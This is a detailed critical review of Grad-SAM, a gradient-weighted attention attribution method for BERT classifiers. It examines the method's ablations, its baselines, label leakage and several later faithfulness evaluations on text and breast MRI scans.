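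The ablations are the most useful part of the experiments because they separate the effect of ReLU from that of the attention weights. In the keep-only test, applying ReLU to the gradient, which keeps only its positive values, raises F1 by 11.3 points on SST, 11.9 on AG News, 23.1 on IMDB and 2.3 on MultiRC. Multiplying the result by the attention weights, which completes Grad-SAM, adds a further 0.4, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. The removal test shows a similar pattern, with ReLU adding 0.7 to 10.7 points and the attention weights adding 0.2 to 1.6.

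Grad-SAM beats all-layer attention by 2.2 to 11.2 points of F1, but using the positive gradients alone, without the attention weights, would keep most of that advantage. Barkan and colleagues describe the weights and the gradients as complementary. The direction of the results supports this, but the gradients contribute much more than the weights.

It is also unclear whether the small gains are real. Barkan and colleagues call the improvements significant but report no repeated runs, error ranges or significance tests. FRESH's test set for SST has 1,821 sentences, and on a set that size 0.4 points is about seven sentences. Retraining alone can change scores by more than that on some tasks. When Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned models on full texts, F1 varied by 0.2 points on SST and AG News and by 1.7 on MultiRC, where they used RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Grad-SAM beats the positive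 gradient in all eight columns, which is some evidence that the attention weights help a little. This is weaker evidence than eight independent wins, because the columns come in pairs that probably share a model and a test set.

The signed product, the closest match in the tables to Serrano and Smith's score, beats all-layer attention on all four datasets in the removal test. But when BERT receives only the top tokens, the signed product trails all-layer attention by 7.7 points on AG News and 9.4 on IMDB.

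Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, got a different result on IMDB with BERT-base. They kept the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and measured how much of the predicted class's probability remained, on a scale where a blank input scores 0. The signed product scored .55 and attention .46. Their formula uses one attention score per token rather than a sum over 144 heads. If that explains the different result, negative gradients may do harm mainly when summed over many heads and layers, and ReLU may matter less for a score that uses one layer. Barkan and colleagues did not test a single-layer version of Grad-SAM, so their ablations cannot confirm this.

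### The comparison with FRESH

Jain and Wallace built FRESH with Wiegreffe and Pinter, with whom they had argued over attention the year before. FRESH trains a new classifier rather than trying to determine what an existing one relied on. A first model, trained on full texts, scores the importance of each word. FRESH keeps only the highest-scoring words of each text and trains the new classifier on these extracts alone. The extract is a faithful explanation in the sense that the new classifier's predictions cannot depend on words it never receives. It does not explain the first model or show which words inside the extract mattered.

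An F1 score from FRESH therefore measures how well a newly trained classifier performs on the extracted words. The keep-only test, as Barkan and colleagues describe it, measures how well the original classifier performs when most of its input is masked. Unlike the original, the new classifier has learned to handle fragments during training. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compared the two kinds of score and found no clear correlation.

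This matters because the baseline figures in the Grad-SAM paper look very much like FRESH's own. For selection of the top words, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues published these averages:

| Macro F1 | SST | AG News | Movies / IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, in FRESH | .68 | .86 | .93 | .66 |
| Input gradient, in Grad-SAM | .682 | .863 | .933 | .654 |
| [CLS] attention, in FRESH | .81 | .91 | .94 | .63 |
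| [CLS] attention, in Grad-SAM | .812 | .911 | .941 | .639 |

Six of the eight scores agree to two decimals, and the other two, both on MultiRC, are within a point. The third column is the strangest because the datasets are different. FRESH used Movies, a small collection with 199 test reviews, while Barkan and colleagues name IMDB and cite the paper that introduced that much larger dataset. One review in 199 changes a score by about half a point, so their own scores of .946 and .949 are too close together to come from single runs on Movies.

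Barkan and colleagues don't say whether they copied the baseline figures or produced them. Their figures have three decimal places and FRESH printed only two, which makes simple copying less likely. They may have rerun FRESH's code, obtained more precise figures, or run both baselines through their own masking test and got nearly the same numbers.

If the figures come from FRESH's pipeline, the top rows of the keep-only table don't measure the same thing as the Grad-SAM row. The models would also differ, since FRESH fine-tuned only the top two layers of its models and used RoBERTa for MultiRC. Grad-SAM leads the better of the two baselines by 0.8 to 1.1 points on every dataset, and differences in training could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. They might even have favoured the baselines, since FRESH's classifiers were trained on fragments. If Barkan and colleagues did run the baselines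 on masked text, the comparison is fair, but then it's a remarkable coincidence that a model not trained on fragments, and tested partly on other reviews, matched FRESH so closely. The comparisons between Grad-SAM and its cut-down versions do not have this problem.

Barkan and colleagues also describe FRESH inaccurately. They write that its methods need an auxiliary model that learns to mask while BERT is being fine-tuned, and they list not needing one as an advantage of Grad-SAM. But FRESH's stages run one after another. A trained extractor is also optional, since FRESH can keep the words with the highest scores instead, and Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that training an extractor did not improve results. FRESH does need its second classifier, but computing [CLS] attention or an input gradient takes no more training than Grad-SAM does.

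### Explaining the true class

On tasks with several classes, Barkan and colleagues use the correct class's logit, which can leak the answer into the keep-only test. Suppose BERT classifies a business article as "world". Grad-SAM, given the label "business", picks the words that raise the business logit, and masking hides most of the words that led to the wrong prediction. BERT may then predict "business", and the test counts this as a success even though BERT misclassified the full text.

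Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. They prove that an attribution method with access to the true label can select features that predict the label better, on average, than the complete input does. Their example is a hospital note in which the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", a patient with a 55 percent chance of readmission may appear to have an 80 percent chance. In their experiments on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes, many methods did better with a subset of the features than with all of them when the true label guided the selection. An imperfect evaluation model can cause the same effect, but they judged leakage to be the main cause, because methods that cannot leak showed a smaller excess. Using the predicted class prevents leakage of the true label on average, since the prediction depends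 only on the input. (It can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is.)

Grad-SAM leads [CLS] attention by 1.0 point of F1 on AG News, the only one of the four datasets with more than two classes. BERT misclassifies roughly 6 percent of AG News articles when given the full text, so correcting one in six of those errors would be enough to produce the lead. [CLS] attention can't benefit in the same way, because it gives the same ranking for every class.

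A measurement from image classification suggests that an effect of this size is plausible. Chefer and colleagues ran their CVPR method for both the predicted and the true class, then masked pixels from most to least relevant. They measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, and got 17.03 for the predicted class and 16.04 for the true class.

For the two-class datasets, the published description has a single logit, so explaining a prediction would not require the true label, and none could leak. But Grad-SAM would then pick positive words even in negative reviews, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of .949 on IMDB. The code most likely chose a class or a sign for each text. If it used the true label to choose, leakage could affect all four datasets.

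Other researchers had avoided the issue. Nguyen explained the predicted class because true labels are usually unavailable. In a 2021 study, Chrysostomou and Aletras scored explanations against the model's own predictions because they held that explanations should be faithful to those predictions.

### The missing baselines

The most basic omission is a comparison with random scores. Whichever method picks the words from a review, some of them will usually reveal its sentiment, so an F1 of .82 is hard to interpret without knowing what arbitrary words would achieve. When Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested how much probability remains on SST, random words scored .38, attention .42 and the signed product .51, so attention was barely better than chance. This omission is most troubling for MultiRC, where the worst method in the keep-only table scores .632 and the full text only .682, so random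 words might do nearly as well.

A random baseline would also have helped rule out the indexing mistake described earlier, which would mean that the all-layer attention row reports results for arbitrarily chosen words.

Barkan and colleagues cite other candidates, including attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, and integrated gradients, which averages the input gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They also cite a 2021 preprint by Chrysostomou and Aletras that included both random scores and integrated gradients and used SST, AG News and MultiRC.

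Chefer and colleagues had made their two methods public by December 2020 and March 2021, before CIKM in November 2021. They had already tested the first on BERT-base with 2,000 film reviews, where it matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than rollout, last-layer attention or an adaptation of Grad-CAM did. That test measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. The second method would have been the more informative comparison because it starts from the same products as Grad-SAM. Running both would have shown whether adding up the layers loses anything compared with tracing relevance through them.

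### The ten examples

Barkan and colleagues also print ten texts, four from AG News and six from SST, with the top 20 percent of tokens according to Grad-SAM and [CLS] attention. BERT classifies all ten correctly when it sees the full text. Two of them show the kind of difference they have in mind:

| Text | Method | Words kept | Prediction from those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A great idea becomes a not great movie" (negative) | Grad-SAM | not, great | negative |
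| | [CLS] attention | becomes, great | positive |
| News that South Korea's allies are playing down its uranium experiments (world) | Grad-SAM | Korea, allies, uranium | world |
| | [CLS] attention | s, scientists, enrich, uranium | science |

In the film review, the two selections differ by one word, which reverses the meaning. In the news item, [CLS] attention fills one of its places with the "s" left over from "Korea's" and selects the scientific words but not the country's name.

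BERT classifies all ten examples correctly from the words Grad-SAM selects and all ten incorrectly from the words [CLS] attention selects. Barkan and colleagues say they picked the examples at random, but the pattern is too clean for that. [CLS] attention has an F1 of .812 on SST and .911 on AG News. If F1 is treated as accuracy, its words can mislead BERT on at most about 21 percent of the SST sentences that BERT originally got right, and on about 9 percent of such AG News articles. The chance of ten failures in ten random picks would then be less than one in a hundred million.

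One explanation is that Barkan and colleagues drew the examples at random from texts where Grad-SAM succeeded and [CLS] attention failed. The examples would then illustrate a difference without showing how common it is. Alternatively, the F1 scores for [CLS] attention may not have been measured on the model in the examples. If .812 and .911 belong to classifiers that FRESH trained on fragments, the original BERT could fail on masked text far more often than one would expect from those scores. That origin would also fit the scores' close match with FRESH's published figures.

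## How the method fared in later tests

Grad-SAM did worse than plain attention in a later, larger test on text. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared twelve attribution methods on BERT-base classifiers for Amazon, Yelp, SST2 (a two-class version of SST) and IMDB reviews, using up to 2,000 texts from each dataset. The test removed the top-ranked 10 percent of tokens, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, and summarized the fall in the class's probability over all nine cuts as an AOPC.

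| AOPC, top-ranked tokens removed first (higher is better) | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | .424 | .412 | .386 | .335 |
| Attention rollout | .327 | .282 | .329 | .339 |
| Signed product | .054 | .045 | .109 | .075 |
| Grad-SAM | .312 | .235 | .356 | .266 |
| Chefer and colleagues (CVPR) | .461 | .473 | .432 | .458 |
| Contrast-CAT | .703 | .687 | .654 | .738 |

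They then repeated the test from the other end of the ranking, where a good method should cost the model little.

| AOPC, bottom-ranked tokens removed first (lower is better) | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | .133 | .093 | .249 | .158 |
| Signed product | .707 | .660 | .681 | .709 |
| Grad-SAM | .139 | .107 | .285 | .118 |
| Contrast-CAT | .058 | .048 | .147 | .047 |

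Grad-SAM averages .29 in the first table, compared with .39 for last-layer attention. On AG News the two are nearly equal, at .270 and .268. Grad-SAM is better at finding words that don't matter than words that do. It comes close to attention at finding the words that don't matter, and does better than attention on IMDB.

This doesn't strictly contradict the 2021 results, because Barkan and colleagues never tested last-layer attention. Their closest baseline was [CLS] attention from the second-to-last layer. Grad-SAM narrowly beat that baseline but later fell well behind last-layer attention, and this difference still needs explaining.

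### The signed product runs backwards

Given the second table, it is hard to believe that the signed product's scores of .045 to .109 repeat the 2021 ablation in more extreme form, or that they are further evidence for ReLU. Removing tokens from the bottom of a ranking is the same as removing them from the top of the reversed ranking, so the signed product with its ranking reversed would have an AOPC of .707, .660, .681 and .709. Those scores are better than Contrast-CAT's on Amazon and SST2, and better than the published score of every older method on all four datasets.

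A ranking that works this well when reversed can't be noise. The most likely cause is a flipped sign in the attention gradients, which would happen if the code differentiated a loss instead of a logit, or used the opposite class's logit. If the Grad-SAM row used the same gradients, ReLU kept the attention that works against the class and discarded the attention that supports it. Grad-SAM could still do much better than the signed product, because a heavily attended token tends to have large products of both signs. The CVPR method also uses attention gradients and does well in the same table, but its gradients may come from separate code.

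The scores may also have other causes. Han and colleagues cite Grad-SAM as an example of a method that relies on a single layer, whereas Barkan and colleagues list the use of several layers among its differences from Grad-CAM, so the test may have used only one layer. Summing rows of the attention matrix instead of columns would also spoil the scores. Han and colleagues took their baselines from the code of two earlier papers, and one of these, *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), has no method called Grad-SAM.

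It does have one called AttGrads, for which Qiang and colleagues cite the Grad-SAM paper. They describe it as combining attention weights with their gradients from all layers and do not mention ReLU, so on paper it is the signed product. Its AOPC beats raw attention on four of six datasets, ties on one and loses on Amazon. Raw attention scores about the same in both papers: .331 and .386 on SST2, .394 and .412 on Yelp. The product of attention and gradient drops from .351 to .109 on SST2 and from .439 to .045 on Yelp. Both papers used BERT-base and deleted tokens, so a difference in implementation is the natural explanation. (AttGrads may include ReLU after all, but that would not explain why Contrast-CAT's signed product works backwards.)

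For *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, researchers re-implemented AttGrads and three related methods, changing how the methods take gradients. They warn that the results could depend on the implementation.

The cause of the reversal is unknown. Until someone repeats the test with gradients that have been checked, Grad-SAM's score of .29 applies only to one implementation, and the signed product's results are poor evidence for using ReLU.

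Much of Contrast-CAT's lead also comes from a filter that uses the same kind of test as the evaluation. The method compares a token's internal vectors with those from texts that the model firmly assigns to another class, which gives 30 sets of scores per text. It discards the sets that do badly in a deletion test and averages the rest. Han and colleagues then evaluate the result with a deletion test. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT's average AOPC falls from .696 to .556, compared with .534 for the best older method. The filter doesn't affect the comparison between Grad-SAM and attention, since neither uses it.

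### Does the explanation depend on the class?

Han and colleagues also ranked the tokens of each text for two different classes and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ. Attention scored 1.00 because its weights are the same for every class. Grad-SAM scored .158 on Amazon, .138 on Yelp, .282 on SST2 and .084 on IMDB. Its explanations change with the class, an advantage over attention that a flipped sign would not have created.

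The test is easy to pass, though, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero. In a two-class task, where evidence for one class counts against the other, an ideal ranking of signed contributions should have a correlation close to −1. Grad-SAM's correlation stays above zero, probably because a token with high attention has some positive products for either class.

Qiang and colleagues left ReLU out of AttCAT so that it could give negative scores. AttCAT multiplies each token's vector by its gradient, weights the result by attention and sums over the layers. In "i do not like this movie", it gives "not" a score of .72 for the negative class and "like" a score of −.37. Grad-SAM cannot give a negative score, so a word that counts against the class looks the same as a word that has no effect.

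### Breast scans and the choice of mask

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested Grad-SAM on breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their model divides each scan into slices and each slice into patches, which serve as tokens. It then classifies the scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. On 116 test scans, they hid the highest-ranked patches in steps of 5 percent and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster.

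They hid the patches in four ways. Three replaced each patch with a fixed value: black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked each patch inside the attention computation, so the model worked as if the patch were absent.

| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | .355 | .409 | .476 | .512 |
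| Grad-SAM | .352 | .373 | .377 | .412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | .346 | .342 | .327 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .332 | .323 | .336 |

With attention masking, Grad-SAM is clearly better than random but clearly worse than the two leading methods. With black patches, every method, including Grad-SAM, is barely distinguishable from random, so someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that Grad-SAM doesn't work at all. The "black" value lies far outside the range of values in the scans, so a few such patches disrupt the model's predictions wherever they are. The clearest evidence is that the same random order scores .512 under one mask and .355 under another.

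Black patches can also fail in the opposite way. *Learning to Explain (2023)*, from Barkan and Koenigstein's group, points out that blackening doesn't change pixels that are already black.

On text, the ranking of methods also depends on the score used. Qiang and colleagues delete words to compute AOPC, but replace them with padding tokens to compute a second score based on log-probabilities. On SST2, AttGrads beats raw attention on AOPC but loses on the log-probability score, and on Amazon the results are reversed. The two scores also use different formulas, so the difference in masking may not fully explain the disagreement.

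Gradient Attention Rollout also combines attention with gradients, but it traces the result through the layers instead of adding the layers up. Its lead of .076 over Grad-SAM suggests that tracing helps, at least in this model.

Poolpol and colleagues then removed class information from the gradient methods to match last-layer attention, which cannot favour a class. They did this by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over all three classes. Gradient Attention Rollout worsened from .336 to .409 and Grad-CAM from .336 to .475. Grad-SAM moved from .412 to .403, a slight improvement well within the margin of error. In this test, class information helped the two leading methods a great deal but made no measurable difference to Grad-SAM. Last-layer attention scored .407, level with both versions of Grad-SAM.

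A test that restored patches to an empty image, highest-ranked first, was less favourable to Grad-SAM. It scored .525, compared with .505 for the random baseline and .562 for last-layer attention. Higher scores are better, but the confidence intervals overlap.

These results cover one task and one model, whose accuracy was only 57 percent. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably argue that an explanation should reflect what a model does, however well it performs, but the ranking of methods may still differ for a stronger model. One score also differs between tables. GMAR, another method that combines attention and gradients, has a deletion score under attention masking of .412 in one table and .445 in another. Grad-SAM's score is the same in both.

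### How much of the text survives

How much input a test keeps can matter as much as the mask. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more words and the model's output stays closer to the original.

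On IMDB reviews with Llama, an open text-generating model, random scoring beat the established methods by leaving more of the review intact. It kept 80 words on average and scored .132 on the test of whether the kept words suffice. Attention kept 17 words and scored .052, and the attribution method DeepLIFT kept 20 and scored .087.

Their correction raises every score $s_i$ in a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

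$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

All methods then keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words, and Huang and Chan compare them across many values of $\pi$. Random scores now rank last on average in the sufficiency test, as they should. The companion test, which removes the important words, still gives odd results. On SST2, with one of the two models, random scores beat all eight real methods.

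Huang and Chan did not test Grad-SAM. The tests described above do not have this flaw, because they remove a fixed share of the input whatever the scores add up to. The size of that share still matters. Barkan and colleagues removed 20 percent of the tokens, which rewards a method for finding a few decisive words. Han and colleagues removed up to 90 percent, which leaves about two words of a typical SST sentence, and their average counts that cut as much as the first.

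Huang and Chan also point out that removing words changes the output both because the words' content is missing and because the model redistributes its attention over the remaining words. They therefore propose a second version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values. This version would suit Grad-SAM better than the usual tests, since Grad-SAM's gradients also leave out any redistribution.

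### Uptake and relatives

Other researchers have mostly used Grad-SAM as a baseline or listed it in surveys. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) lists it and judges it suitable for images, and the MRI study later applied it to them. Huang and Chan call it an improvement over raw attention, as Barkan and colleagues had claimed, but Contrast-CAT had already reported the opposite.

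LeGrad, a 2025 method for image transformers, keeps the positive part of the attention gradient and drops the multiplication by the attention weight. The multiplication added little in the 2021 ablations, which gives some support for dropping it.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, comes closer to Grad-SAM than its ancestry suggests. They adapted it from Grad-ECLIP, a method for models that match images with captions. It explains one generated token at a time. For input token $i$ in a given layer, the score is

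$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is component $c$ of the token's value vector, $\lambda_i$ is its attention weight and $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to component $c$ of the attention output. This is the same expression as $\max(0,\, g_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j))$, the form that an entry of Grad-SAM's matrix $H$ takes when written out. Grad-ELLM applies it only to the position that is about to produce the next token. It also replaces the softmax weights with a flatter measure of how well query and key match, so that a few tokens don't take nearly all the credit.

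Grad-ELLM has the best average in the word-removal test on both Llama and Mistral, but on one of these models its lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ reach 2.4, while those on the other four datasets stay below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on that model, behind raw attention and others. In the sufficiency test, it ranks in the middle or lower.

### What Barkan and Koenigstein did next

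Barkan and Koenigstein applied the product of attention and gradient to images. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of any method that takes the gradient at a single point. Suppose a logit rises with an attention weight until the weight reaches 0.5, then stays flat. At a weight of 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the weight's Grad-SAM score is also zero, even though removing the weight would lower the logit. The 2023 method scales the image and the last layer's attention matrices down towards zero in ten steps each and averages over the combinations. This takes 100 evaluations, or 1,000 if the second-to-last layer is included, compared with one for Grad-SAM.

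At each step, the group's later method multiplies attention matrices by their gradients, then combines the layers by rollout, which traces attention through the layers instead of adding them. Yet the group reports that replacing rollout's matrix product with a sum worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the MRI study, where the tracing method clearly outperformed Grad-SAM. Those two methods may differ in more than how they combine layers.

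For image transformers, the new method is compared with the two methods by Chefer and colleagues that the Grad-SAM paper had left out, but not with Grad-SAM itself. On one standard model, the area under the curve when the most relevant pixels are removed first is 14.96 for the new method and 17.03 and 17.32 for the other two, where lower is better. Every result is reported for both the predicted and the true class, which deals with the ambiguity in the 2021 experiments. *Deep Integrated Explanations (2023)*, from the same group, presents another method for vision models.

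By 2026 the two were openly criticizing heat maps in general. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) argue that saliency maps show which regions a model relies on but not which concepts drive its decision. Their new method finds named concepts, such as a yellow beak, and estimates how much each contributes. The criticism has less force for text, because a highlighted word has a meaning that a patch of pixels lacks. It still applies to a case like "film" in a positive review, where the highlight would be correct but would not explain why the word counted.

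Elisha and colleagues limit their concept maps to convolutional networks. They write that vision transformers lack a built-in correspondence between internal positions and places in the image, and they leave that problem to future work. Grad-SAM relies on the same kind of correspondence for text.
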